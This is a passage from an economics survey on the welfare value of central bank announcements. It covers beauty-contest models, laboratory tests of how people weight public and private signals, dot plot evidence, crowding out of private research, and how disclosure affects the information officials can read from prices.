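All these results assume that everyone is alike and cares about the same average. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, lets each person care about matching particular others. Like Woodford's, the measure of welfare adds up everyone's losses, including those from disagreement. If everyone cares equally strongly about matching others, public information always helps, and it helps more when that desire is stronger. But it can do harm if a small, tightly connected core has many followers.

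In Murayama's simplest example, Bob and Carol want to match each other, Ann wants to match Bob, and nobody wants to match Ann. Let β = 1 and α = 1/9, so that accuracy alone would justify a weight of 0.1 on the public signal. Suppose Bob and Carol put a weight of 0.95 on matching each other, and Ann puts 0.3 on matching Bob. Bob and Carol then give the public signal a weight of 0.69, and Ann gives it 0.29.

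The announcement cuts Bob's and Carol's losses from 1.95 to 0.40 each, because they now agree closely. Ann's loss rises from 1.30 to 1.49 because Bob has moved further from θ, and she can't stay close to both him and θ. The total still improves with one follower like Ann, but with sixteen, the followers' losses outweigh Bob's and Carol's gains. If eight followed Bob and eight followed Carol, a planner would have Bob and Carol give the announcement a weight of only 0.32.

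Ann can be harmed only if private signals make up more than about 81 per cent of total precision, so the announcement must again be imprecise compared with what people already know. The effect of an announcement also depends on the pattern of links, so a regulator who knew only the average strength of people's desire to match could easily misjudge it. Murayama notes that markets in which dealers trade directly with each other often have a dense core, while supply chains tend to have hubs with few links between them.

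### What the scheme leaves out, and what behaviour can't reveal

Quadratic payoffs and normally distributed signals keep the mathematics manageable. Angeletos and Pavan regard them as a reasonable approximation for other economies with a single equilibrium, if both volatility and dispersion reduce welfare. Those conditions exclude cases like the 2004 investment model when r is above one half or when there is more than one equilibrium.

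*Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) doesn't assume quadratic payoffs and studies people who learn from the actions of those before them. One source is socially more valuable than another, whatever people's aims, only if it passes a stricter test than Blackwell's. If a source never makes anyone very sure, everyone may choose the same safe action regardless of what they learn from it, and later people then learn nothing by watching them.

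The scheme also takes the precision of private signals as given. *Impacts of Public Information* (2022) shows that when people choose how much to find out and their actions are complements, more public information can even reduce total information.

The biggest practical difficulty is measuring r*. An economist who knows α and β can work out r from behaviour. If firms give a signal with α = 1/8 a weight of 1/3 when β = 1, then r must be 3/4. But g and h don't appear in the rule that firms follow, so data on how prices or investment respond to announcements fit an r* of 0 as well as an r* of 0.96, however long the record. To estimate r*, an economist also needs to know how much harm disagreement and volatility do, for example how much output the economy loses when similar firms charge different prices.

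A rough estimate may be enough, though. If people respond correctly to θ when they know it and r = 3/4, policy makers only need to know whether r* is above one half. If r is below one half, any r* of zero or more passes the test.

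## Whether people really overreact to public signals

The conclusions so far all assume that people give a public signal the weight that theory predicts. This is hard to check in a real economy, where nobody knows α, β or r for certain. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets all three and can measure the weight directly.

### Students in pairs

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested the model on 288 participants in Strasbourg, mostly students. In each round, a computer paired them at random and drew a number θ between 50 and 450. Both members of a pair saw the same hint, y, and each also saw a private hint, x. Every hint was equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 of θ, so public and private hints were equally precise. Each player then chose a number, a, and lost points for missing θ and for missing the partner's number. With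 r = 1/2, for example, the payoff was

200 − (a − θ)² − (a − partner's number)².

Players earned about €24 on average. With equally precise hints, a player who cared only about accuracy would put a weight of 0.50 on the public one, and the equilibrium weight is 1/(2 − r). Where the table gives two measured weights, they come from groups that played the games in different orders.

| r | Equilibrium weight on the public hint | Measured weight | Weight that would earn the pair most |
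|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77, 0.82 | 1 |

People moved in the predicted direction, but by less than theory predicts. At r = 1/2 they exceeded the accurate weight by about 0.04 to 0.06, compared with a predicted 0.17. These figures come from the later rounds of each game (except at r = 0, which had only five rounds), and behaviour at r = 1/2 and r = 1/4 showed no trend towards equilibrium. At r = 1/4 the players were hard to distinguish from people with no wish to match anyone.

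Whether this counts as overreaction depends on the measure of welfare. If only the distance from θ matters, as Morris and Shin assume, the best weight is 0.50 and the players slightly overreacted. But the payoffs in the experiment were like Woodford's, with both players losing when they disagreed. By that standard, even the equilibrium weight is too low, and the players underreacted.

They also had little reason to learn. At r = 1/2, a pair using the equilibrium weight would average about 174 points each per round, compared with about 170 for a pair using the measured weight.

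### Thinking a few steps ahead

One explanation is that people stop partway along Keynes's chain of guesses about guesses, which economists call level-k reasoning. In Cornand and Heinemann's version, a level-1 player ignores everyone else and picks the best estimate of θ. A level-2 player assumes the others are at level 1 and chooses the best response, a level-3 player does the same for level 2, and so on. Equilibrium requires the chain to continue forever. The idea became prominent through guessing games. Rosemarie Nagel found in 1995 that people playing them typically reason only a few steps ahead.

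The weights are easy to work out for Morris and Shin's large population. Let m = β/(α + β) again, so that the public signal deserves a weight of 1 − m for its accuracy. If the others give it a weight of w, the best response is to give it

(1 − m) + rmw.

If we start from 1 − m and apply this rule repeatedly, the deserved weight is multiplied by 1 + rm at level 2, 1 + rm + (rm)² at level 3, and 1/(1 − rm) in equilibrium. The next table applies this to the earlier poor forecast, with β = 1, α = 1/8 and r = 3/4. It uses Morris and Shin's loss, which equals 1 when the policy maker publishes nothing.

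| Depth of reasoning | Weight on the forecast | Multiple of the deserved weight | Loss with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Level 2 | 0.19 | 1.67 | 0.94 |
| Level 3 | 0.23 | 2.11 | 1.03 |
| Level 4 | 0.27 | 2.41 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 3 | 1.33 |

If firms reason at level 2, the central bank should publish this forecast, even though this example had been the strongest case for withholding it. At level 3 the bank should withhold it, but publishing would do only slight harm.

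The level-2 result is general. In Morris and Shin's model, publishing is worse than silence only when the multiple is above 2. At level 2 it is 1 + rm, which stays below 2 because r and m are both below 1. Cornand and Heinemann prove something stronger. The level-2 loss can be written as

1/(α + β) + r²αβ/(α + β)³,

where the second term is the cost of overreaction, and the total falls whenever α rises. So with level-2 reasoning, a more precise announcement always helps. At level 3, they found harm only when r was above 0.6 and private information was at least five times as precise as public information.

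In Woodford's version, where agreement has value, private information always helps in equilibrium. With level-2 reasoning, it can do harm if r is above about 0.6 and private signals are less than three times as precise as the public signal. People then rely on their private signals more than is good for the group, and more precise private signals increase that reliance.

Almost all the groups in Strasbourg were on the safe side of this line. They gave the public hint a weight below 0.625, which is the weight a level-2 player in a pair gives it at r = 1/2.

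### Why the weights are low

Limited depth may not be the whole explanation. Cornand and Heinemann also asked players to guess their partner's estimate of θ. The correct guess puts a weight of 0.25 on one's own private hint. Players who had already played the coordination games put 0.28 on it, but players who had not yet played one put 0.43 on it. They seem not to have realised how much a shared hint reveals about what the other person believes. These mistakes were too small to account for the low weights in most groups, so Cornand and Heinemann conclude that limited depth probably also plays a part.

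In *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, Szkup and Trevino (2025) further support the idea that people struggle with other people's information. Their participants also played in pairs, but first chose how precise a private signal to buy. People who faced the same task without a partner used their information roughly as well as they should. Those with a partner gave their private signals far too much weight, even when the partner was a computer that they knew would play the equilibrium strategy, so doubts about the partner's intelligence can't be the reason. The bias shrank drastically when the experimenters told people the best estimate of what their partner had seen.

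That last result makes me hesitate to apply the laboratory weights to financial markets. Traders have surveys of forecasters and constant commentary on what everyone else thinks, which is roughly the help that corrected the bias. They also get far more practice than 30 rounds. In Strasbourg, players who had already played the pure matching game (r = 1) gave the public hint more weight at r = 1/2 than those who had not, at least in the early rounds. A small firm that sets its prices once a year is probably more like the students.

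It is also unclear how literally to take the levels. Level-k reasoning could not explain the bias in Szkup and Trevino's experiment. *Level-k reasoning in a generalized beauty contest* (Shapiro, Shi and Zillante, 2014) varied how much players cared about matching each other and whether they all had the same information. Level-k models predicted choices well when the wish to match was strong and everyone had the same information. They did much worse when players had private information, the case that matters for central banks. "Level 2" is therefore better read as a summary of average weights than as a description of how each person thinks.

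### When the public signal is poor

The case for restraint is about announcements much less precise than what people already know, so experiments with equally precise hints are a weak test of it. Donald Dale and John Morgan examined poor signals in their 2012 *Experiments on the Social Value of Public Information*. Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014), in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, report that an extra private signal of lower quality improved people's decisions, but that people gave a poor public signal more weight than was efficient, which lowered welfare. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to the harm Morris and Shin warned about.

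Cornand and Baeriswyl's own experiment suggests that the wish to match others is only part of the reason. They put 108 participants in Lyon into groups of six. Private hints always fell within 10 of θ, while the public hint fell within 5, 10 or 20, depending on the stage. In every round, each person first estimated θ, with a payoff that depended only on accuracy, and then chose a number in a coordination game with r = 0.85 or r = 0.5. Comparing the two answers separates what people believed from what they did to match the others. The table shows the weights on the public hint, with r = 0.85 for the game.

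| Public hint falls within | Estimating θ, best weight | Estimating θ, measured | Game, equilibrium weight | Game, measured (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of θ | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 10 of θ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 20 of θ | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.6 |

People gave the precise public hint too little weight and the imprecise one too much, even when they had no reason to think about anyone else. Their estimates gave the imprecise hint four times the weight it should have had. Weighting each hint in inverse proportion to the width of its range would give the precise public hint a weight of 0.67 and the imprecise one 0.33, fairly close to the weights they used. They may have followed a rule of thumb like this.

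In the game, players gave the poor public hint a weight of about 0.6, well above the equilibrium. Roughly half of the excess over 0.09 already appeared in their estimates, before matching was involved. In Morris and Shin's model, the excess comes entirely from the wish to match. In Lyon, it came partly from misjudgement, which is closer to Bernanke's complaint that people forget how far off a forecast might be. An official could reduce misjudgement by explaining the margin of error better, but that would not reduce overreaction in Morris and Shin's sense.

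Did the poor hint make the participants worse off? Suppose everyone always gave it a weight of 0.6. The average squared distance from θ would be about 53, compared with 33 if they all ignored it. By Morris and Shin's measure, then, the hint does considerable harm. But the game paid

400 − 1.5(a − θ)² − 8.5(a − average of the others)²,

so agreement was worth a lot. Participants who ignored the public hint would average about 10 points a round, and those who gave it a weight of 0.6 would average about 266. The same weight on the same hint is either a serious mistake or a large gain, depending on what disagreement costs.

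### Markets and the dot plot

Evidence from real announcements is harder to interpret. Cornand and Heinemann cite two early studies. Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher studied market responses to statements by members of the Fed's rate-setting committee, and argued that imprecise public information made the committee's later decisions harder to predict. Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied lenders to the same firms. When information about the borrowers became public, defaults rose and firms' debt fell permanently. The lenders appear to have reacted to each other, but a lender who learns what other lenders know also learns about the borrower, and may be right to pull back.

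The Fed's dot plot offers a cleaner test, since it gives a number on a known date. The Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026) compares the median projection with what investors had predicted in surveys, from 2015 to 2026. When the projected path of interest rates was 0.25 percentage points higher than expected, market expectations rose by only about 0.05 points that day. The response was almost the same after allowing for surprises in the Fed's growth and inflation projections. Investors therefore seem to use the dots mainly to learn about the Fed's reaction function, the rule that links economic conditions to its decisions.

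A response of one fifth could still be an overreaction. If we treat it as a weight in the model, people with r = 0 would give a weight of 0.2 to a public signal a quarter as precise as their private one. People with r = 3/4 would give the same weight to a public signal only one sixteenth as precise as their private one, although its precision justifies less than a third of that weight.

Over about the next two quarters, market expectations rose to roughly 0.18 points above where they had started, and the Fed's actual rate ended up there too. Taken at face value, this means investors' expectations should have risen by that much on the first day, so they gave the dots too little weight. But the estimates are imprecise, and the Chicago Fed could not rule out that the first response was about right. It interprets the caution as a sign that investors understand the dots to be uncertain forecasts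 that depend on how the economy develops. That seems a reasonable explanation for the small first response, but not for why expectations kept rising.

### Forecasts that stay near old projections

In *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, Engstrom (2026) studies the period between one set of projections and the next. The Fed updates the dots only once a quarter, while news about the economy arrives all the time. If forecasters used that news properly, the distance between their forecasts and the old dots would not predict their errors. Engstrom finds that it does, and that private forecasts of interest rates moved away from the old dots too slowly. Market prices showed a weaker version of the same pattern, even after allowing for economic conditions and for the extra return that investors demand for risk.

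In December 2021, for example, the median dot implied fairly gradual rate rises. By early 2022, inflation data and the Fed's own statements pointed to much faster ones, yet Engstrom shows that surveys and market rates moved away from the December path only slowly.

This is too much weight on a public signal, but it is not obviously the overreaction that Morris and Shin described. In their model, people's actions lean towards the announcement but their estimates of θ do not, whereas predictable forecast errors suggest that the forecast itself is inefficient. The errors could still fit their model if professional forecasters who fear being wrong alone report numbers close to everyone else's, because the published forecast would then be an action in a beauty contest. Allen, Morris and Shin showed that market prices can also lean towards public information when traders plan to sell soon. But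 forecasters who are busy, or who trust the Fed to do what it projected, would produce much the same pattern. Engstrom notes that survey errors already had a predictable link with past revisions, separate from their link with the dots, so some of the slowness has nothing to do with the Fed.

Slow adjustment would reconcile the two studies of the dot plot, one finding that investors give the dots too little weight on the day of publication and the other that forecasters give them too much weight later. People are slow to absorb the dots when they come out, and a month later they are just as slow to move from the dots to newer information, such as an inflation report. Morris and Shin's model can't produce this pattern, because everyone in it acts once. If slowness is the main problem, the remedy is probably to update the projections more often rather than to publish less.

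Warsh (2026) drew a different lesson in *In Our Time*, a speech at Jackson Hole in August 2026. He argued that saying too much about future decisions can lead markets, businesses and households astray, and cited Engstrom's results in support. Those results do support the point about slow adjustment, but Engstrom also finds that the dots predicted interest rates better than consensus surveys and several market-based measures at many horizons. Engstrom concludes that official guidance can make forecasts more accurate on average even while it slows their response to news. Without the dots, investors would respond faster to each inflation report but start from less accurate forecasts.

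## Whether public information replaces what people would find out for themselves

Most models in this debate give each person a private signal of fixed precision, β. Real firms pay for their information by commissioning surveys, subscribing to forecasts and employing analysts, and some of them will spend less when a central bank publishes a good forecast. Because of this effect, which economists call crowding out, an announcement can add less to what people know than its precision suggests, and can even leave them knowing less.

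Take a firm that cares only about accuracy. With a public signal of precision α, its expected squared error is 1/(α + β). Suppose each unit of private precision costs c. The firm keeps buying until one more unit would reduce the squared error by no more than it costs:

1/(α + β)² = c.

Total precision, α + β, is then 1/√c regardless of α. With c = 1, the firm buys β = 1 if the central bank publishes nothing and β = 7/8 if the bank publishes a forecast with α = 1/8. The firm is equally well informed either way, and its only gain from the forecast is the 1/8 it saves on research.

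A constant price per unit of precision makes sense for sources such as surveys, since two equally good, independent surveys give twice the precision of one. But firms probably use their cheapest sources first, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If the total cost is β²/2, the firm cuts β only from 1 to about 0.92. Total precision then rises to 1.04, a gain of about a third of the precision the forecast added.

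### Why wanting to match others strengthens the effect

In Morris and Shin's beauty contest, a firm that gives its private signal a weight of κ loses κ²/β on average from the error in that signal. A little more private precision is therefore worth κ²/β², and a public signal lowers this value by lowering κ. Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, writes the condition for how much people buy as

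(1 − r)²/[α + β(1 − r)]² = C′(β),

where C′(β) is the cost of one more unit. If that cost is a constant c, the solution is

β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r),

until β reaches zero. Each unit of public precision displaces 1/(1 − r) units of private precision, which is four units when r = 3/4. With c = 1, the poor forecast from the earlier example (α = 1/8) cuts β from 1 to 1/2. Total precision falls from 1 to 0.625, so publishing the forecast leaves every firm with a worse estimate of θ.

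β falls for three reasons. A firm that cared only about accuracy would cut β to 0.875, because the forecast already gives it some of the information it would otherwise buy. A firm with r = 3/4 would cut to 0.625 even if the others kept buying as much as before, because it expects them to follow the forecast and wants its action to be close to theirs. But the others also cut back, so their average action tracks θ less closely, which makes knowing θ less useful, and every firm ends up at 0.5.

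The last of these steps is an instance of a general result in Hellwig and Veldkamp (2008), *Knowing What Others Know*. People want the information others have if they are trying to act as others do, and information others lack if they are trying to do the opposite.

This holds for private signals with independent errors as well as for shared information. Suppose θ has a variance of 1 before anyone gets a signal. A person with r = 3/4 wants to hit the target θ/4 + 3ā/4, where ā is the average action. If the others know nothing, ā doesn't vary and the target has a variance of 1/16. If they know θ exactly, ā equals θ and the target has a variance of 1, so learning θ is worth sixteen times as much to this person as when the others know nothing.

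The effect is reversed for strategic substitutes. With r = −1, the target is 2θ − ā, and learning θ is worth four times as much when the others don't know it as when they do.

### Pages that nobody else reads

A forecast on a website is public only if people read it. Hellwig and Veldkamp compare choosing what to learn to picking pages from a newspaper that everyone receives. Reading a page that everyone else reads helps a person predict what the others will do. If nobody else reads it, the page is only private information. At r = 3/4, an extra page that others ignore is worth a sixteenth as much as one they all read.

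Because of this gap, several outcomes can be self-sustaining. In one version of their model, with a prior precision of 1 and a marginal cost of 1/4, people might all settle on reading pages with a combined precision anywhere from 1 to 7. An official who publishes more can't be sure which of these outcomes will follow. The problem disappears if people choose how precise an independent private signal to buy, as most work on crowding out assumes.

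In *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games*, Myatt and Wallace (2012) distinguish a source's accuracy (how closely it tracks θ) from its clarity (how easy it is to understand). An unclear source leaves each reader with a different impression, so it is a poor guide to what others will do. In their beauty-contest model, people focus on the clearest sources available, even if those are not very accurate. The more people care about matching each other, the fewer sources they use.

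In the experiment in *Clarity Trumps Content* (Banerjee, Qu and Zhao, 2018), players who chose their own signals neglected an informative but unclear source even more than the theory predicts. When the experimenters handed out the signals, players neglected the unclear one less than predicted, which fits the shallow reasoning found in other beauty contest experiments. A short, clear official statement could therefore draw attention away from better but messier evidence, even if the central bank is not well informed.

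Official information can also crowd out attention to other official information. In April 2012 the Fed's statement predicted "exceptionally low" interest rates at least through late 2014, but only four of the seventeen individual forecasts published with it showed rates at zero by the end of that year. Chahrour (2013), in *Public Communication and Information Acquisition*, cites this example and models a central bank that chooses how many signals to release. Each signal takes effort to read, and people can't coordinate on which ones they choose. If the bank releases four and everyone reads four, they all know the same things. If it releases eight and everyone still reads four, each signal reaches only half the audience and is a weaker guide to what others will do, so people may read fewer than four.

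In Chahrour's model, a central bank should publish some signals, but fewer than people would willingly read. Each signal should be as precise as possible.

### Counting what people save

Crowding out leaves firms less well informed, but it also saves them the time and money they would have spent on research. Ui (2014) reports a 2008 result by Luca Colombo and Gianluca Femminis that if each unit of private precision costs the same, these savings always outweigh any harm from the announcement, however imprecise it is and however much people want to match each other. If that cost is c, each extra unit of public precision raises the average payoff by exactly c until people stop buying private information.

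Ui shows that this holds for every r only if the cost per unit is constant. If the cost per unit rises with β, firms cut back less and save less, and the harm Morris and Shin described can return. The table applies Ui's formulas to the poor forecast, with r = 3/4 and costs chosen so that β = 1 when the central bank publishes nothing.

| Cost of one more unit of private precision | β with the forecast | Extra loss from worse actions | Research cost saved | Change in average payoff |
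|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | +0.13 |
| Rises in proportion to β | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.26 | +0.04 |
| Rises in proportion to β⁴ | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| β can't change | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |

Firms act on worse information in the first row than in the last, yet they are better off.

Let e be the percentage by which the cost of an extra unit rises when β rises by 1 per cent. A more precise announcement can do harm only if r is above (e + 2)/(2e + 2). This threshold is 1 when e = 0, 3/4 when e = 1 and 0.6 when e = 4, and it approaches Morris and Shin's 1/2 as e grows. Even in the third row, where e = 4, publishing is better than silence once α is above about 0.22, compared with 0.5 when private information is fixed.

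The benefit depends on counting the research costs. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, also considers officials who care only about how close people's actions are to θ. Crowding out then strengthens the case for restraint. With a constant cost, a more precise announcement can do harm at any r above zero, and with a cost that rises in proportion to β, it can do harm at any r above 1/4. An official who worries only about mispriced goods or misdirected investment could therefore oppose an announcement that makes firms better off overall. But leaving the costs out seems wrong, since an analyst who no longer has to duplicate the central bank's work can do something else.

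### Whether people do too much research or too little

Less research benefits society if people were doing too much of it and harms society if they were doing too little. In *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014) use the general payoffs from Angeletos and Pavan and find that people who use their information efficiently may still gather the wrong amount.

The reason is that better private information changes how much people's actions differ, which can affect everyone. Szkup (2012) sets out the conditions in slides for a discussion of the paper, also titled *Information Acquisition and Welfare*. Suppose people respond to θ as they should and r equals r*. They gather too little information if differences among other people's actions hurt them, because they don't consider how a more accurate action of their own would benefit others. They gather too much if those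 differences help them, as in a contest that is easier to win against badly informed rivals.

People who use information inefficiently also gather it inefficiently. When other people's differences have no direct effect, people with r above r* rely so heavily on the public signal that they gather too little private information, and people with r below r* gather too much. People who respond too weakly to θ also gather too little, because they benefit less than they should from knowing θ.

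The next table shows how much this matters for the three payoffs from the dispute over whether agreement has value. Firms behave the same way in every row. The central bank has published almost nothing, r = 3/4, and one unit of private precision costs 1. Each firm therefore buys β = 1, and an extra unit is worth 1 to the firm that buys it. The last two columns give the gain in average payoff per unit of public precision.

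| Effect of other people's disagreement on each person | Worth of an extra unit of private precision to the group | Amount of research | Gain from public precision, β fixed | Gain from public precision, β adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gain (Morris and Shin) | 0.25 | Too much | −2 | 1 |
| None | 1 | Right | 4 | 4 |
| A loss (Woodford) | 1.75 | Too little | 10 | 7 |

In Morris and Shin's model, three quarters of what a firm gains from better private information comes at the expense of other firms. Each unit of precision in the announcement does direct harm of 2, but it also displaces four units of private precision. Those units cost 1 apiece and are worth only 0.25 apiece to the group, so displacing them saves 3, for a net gain of 1. In Woodford's version, each displaced unit would have been worth 0.75 more than it cost, so crowding out reduces the announcement's value from 10 to 7.

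This pattern is general. Colombo and colleagues show, in Ui's summary, that allowing for crowding out lowers the value of public information if and only if people gather too little private information. Even then, a more precise announcement always helps if r is not far above r*. In the beauty contest, crowding out can make a harmful announcement beneficial, but not the reverse.

Whether firms do too much or too little research can change as official information improves. In the beauty contest with these numbers, given how firms use their research, they do too much of it when α is below 1/8 and too little when α is above 1/8. Above that point, they give the public signal more than half the weight, and better private signals would help bring their actions back towards θ.

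Financial traders may gather too much information. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives find in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* that traders over-invest in private information as it becomes cheaper. Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2025) show in *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* that when investment has spillovers, a suitable subsidy to it can lead firms to gather and use information in society's interest, even though the government can't observe them doing either. With such a subsidy, officials would have less reason to use disclosure to manage how much research firms do.

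### When officials don't know what research costs

An official who knew the cost of private information could calculate the best amount to disclose. In Ui's 2022 analysis, that amount depends on how movements in the average action, including those that correctly follow θ, affect welfare. If these movements raise welfare, the best policy is to publish everything or nothing, and if they lower it, to publish part of the information or nothing.

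Publishing nothing can be best in a Cournot industry if welfare means firms' total profits after research costs. Suppose the cost of an extra unit of precision rises in proportion to β. A more precise announcement can then lower profits only if r is below −3/2, compared with −1/2 when private information is fixed. Publishing nothing is better than perfect disclosure if r is below about −3, at least when firms would learn far more from their own research than everyone already knew.

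But officials rarely know what firms spend on research, or what more of it would cost. So Ui also looks for the policy that does best in the worst case, across all cost functions in which each unit of precision costs at least as much as the one before. Firms' behaviour shows the cost of the last unit they buy, but not their total spending. If they buy precision β = 1 and the last unit costs 1, they have spent 1 in total if every unit cost the same, 0.5 if the unit cost rose in proportion to β, and only 0.2 if it rose in proportion to β⁴. The worst case is therefore a constant unit cost, which is also when an announcement saves firms the most.

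Full disclosure is therefore the safe choice in the Cournot industry for every negative r, including values at which silence would be best if officials knew the costs. In the beauty contest, each improvement in the announcement raises welfare in the worst case. Ui presents this as a new argument for central bank transparency, but it is an argument for officials who know very little. An official with good evidence that firms' research was cheap, and that further research would be hard to buy, would have no reason to assume the opposite.

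### When people can choose what to learn

In all these models, a person buys a signal about θ and chooses only how precise it is. The theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, lets people design any signal they like, at a cost proportional to how much it reduces their uncertainty, measured by entropy. Halving the variance of an estimate then costs the same whatever the starting variance, so each extra unit of precision costs less as people learn more.

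Crowding out is then stronger than when each unit of precision costs the same. Suppose again that r = 3/4 and that people choose β = 1 under silence. A public signal with α = 0.05 reduces β to 0.8 when the cost per unit is constant, but to about 0.62 when the cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy. Ui (2022), in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, finds that more public information lowers the total amount that people know if and only if their actions are strategic complements.

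This reverses some earlier conclusions. In the beauty contest, a more precise announcement can do harm at lower values of r than in Morris and Shin's model, but only at higher values if each extra unit of private information costs as much as the last or more. More precise public information can now lower firms' total profits in industries where each firm's investment strongly encourages others to invest, and no longer in Cournot industries, where actions are substitutes. A little public information is always better than none, because people who know almost nothing spend more than is efficient on finding out. Depending on the payoffs, officials should publish either everything or a limited amount.

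In Ui's model everyone receives the announcement without effort. Hébert and La'O (2020), in *Information Acquisition, Efficiency, and Non-Fundamental Volatility*, assume instead that learning even public information takes attention, and let people learn about each other's actions as well as about θ. Non-fundamental volatility is movement in the average action that θ does not explain, such as movement caused by a mistaken forecast. With the entropy cost, an efficient equilibrium exists without non-fundamental volatility, because people use their attention to learn about θ and have no reason to spend it on the error in somebody's forecast of θ.

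Another cost function, based on Fisher information, produces both non-fundamental volatility and inefficiency. So whether an official error affects people's decisions depends partly on what makes learning hard, and economists don't agree on how to measure that. A headline number that reaches everyone without effort is closer to Ui's free signal, while a long technical report is closer to Hébert and La'O's costly one.

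### Evidence of crowding out

In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which participants had no reason to match each other's guesses. Each participant had to guess whether a jar was red or blue. The jar held 100 balls, 60 of its own colour and 40 of the other. Participants got four free draws and could buy up to five more, but each extra draw lowered the prize for a correct guess. According to the full paper, *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), some participants saw the free draws before deciding what to buy, some saw them afterwards, and some saw half before and half after.

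The experimenters concluded that crowding out depended on timing, and the arithmetic suggests why. Someone who sees four red balls is already 84 per cent sure that the jar is red, and five more draws could change the guess only if all five were blue. Someone who sees two red and two blue has a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly, and five more draws would raise it to 68 per cent. People who see free information first can therefore judge whether they need more. If the central bank publishes its forecast after a firm has paid for its own survey, the firm can no longer save that money.

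The stronger form of crowding out also requires firms to foresee that other firms will do less research. In *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, Spurlino (2026) had people play a two-player trading game in which learning took real effort, and argues that people are poor at predicting how much their opponent knows. If firms are no better at it, β in the example above would probably fall from 1 to somewhere closer to 0.625 instead of all the way to 0.5, since 0.625 is what a firm would choose if it expected the others to carry on as before.

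Evidence from outside the laboratory is indirect. Between 1993 and 1996, American companies' official filings went online in stages through a system called EDGAR. Before that, investors had to wait for reports in the post, follow the news or visit one of a few public reading rooms. *More is Less* examines how closely companies' investment followed Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. After a company's filings went online, this link weakened by 36.9 per cent. The study attributes this to investors doing less research of their own, so that managers learned less from share prices.

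The size of the drop and the staggered timing make this hard to dismiss, but the measure does not capture how much research anyone did. Managers might also have learned less from share prices because those prices now mostly reflected the managers' own filings, even if investors did as much research as before. And company accounts are a different kind of information from a forecast of the whole economy.

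Crowe's study of countries that adopted inflation targets is closer to the central bank's problem, and it found no sign that private forecasts became less accurate as official information improved. This is evidence against crowding out strong enough to reduce forecasters' total knowledge, but they could still have replaced some of their own work with the central bank's and remained about as accurate as before.

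## Whether disclosure spoils the market signals that officials read

Morris and Shin's second argument for restraint in disclosure is that firms may keep doing their own research but stop acting on it. Nobody else could then use the firms' prices to learn what they know.

The argument that disclosure spoils market signals starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 case against central planning. He argued that knowledge of the economy exists only in scattered pieces, and that prices combine them better than any planning office could. A shopkeeper knows far less about the economy than a central bank's forecasters, but more about trade on one street. So even if official forecasts beat every private forecast, as Romer and Romer found, officials may still learn a lot from shopkeepers' combined knowledge. In *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, Morris and Shin (2005) argue that a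 central bank can't both steer market expectations and treat them as independent evidence.

Bernanke said in a 2004 speech that an open central bank would make asset prices more efficient and bring investors' expectations closer to its own. Morris and Shin agree that investors' expectations would move closer to the central bank's, but they think this is a reason to doubt that openness would make prices more efficient.

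### Reading the average action through noise

In the beauty contest, the average action is

ā = κθ + (1 − κ)y, where κ = β(1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)].

Suppose an official sees ā with an error of variance 1/γ, perhaps because some people trade for reasons unrelated to θ. The official knows the announcement, y, and can subtract its effect on ā, which leaves κθ plus the error. Dividing by κ gives a reading of θ but also magnifies the error, so the reading has a precision of only γκ².

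The table shows what happens as the announcement improves, with β = 1 and γ = 1.

| Precision of the announcement (α) | Weight on private signals (κ), r = 3/4 | Precision of the official's reading, r = 3/4 | Precision of the official's reading, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

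At α = 1 and r = 3/4, if demand is one point stronger than announced, the average action rises by only 0.2 points. An official who observes the average action with a standard error of one point will probably miss that rise.

The last column shows that even people with no wish to match each other rely less on their own information when a good announcement is available, and they are right to. This loss can therefore occur without overreaction, though the wish to match makes it worse. It also occurs whether or not agreement has value, the point on which critics attacked the 2002 model. It does depend on noise, because an official who saw ā exactly could subtract y and recover θ perfectly for any κ above zero.

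### A central bank that depends on prices

Morris and Shin then repeat the process, with the fundamental changing each period by a random amount with a variance of 1. The central bank learns about the fundamental only by observing people's actions, with noise and one period late. It either keeps its running estimate private or publishes it every period. If it publishes, people rely on the estimate, so their actions reveal less and the bank's next estimate is less accurate.

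After enough periods the bank's precision settles at the value of α that solves

1/α = 1 + 1/(α + g).

The value of g is γ for a silent bank and γκ² for a bank that publishes. Morris and Shin use β = 1 and r = 0.85. Their equations give the following results, with r = 0 added for comparison.

| Precision with which the bank sees the average action (γ) | Bank's precision if silent | If it publishes, r = 0 | If it publishes, r = 0.85 |
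|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

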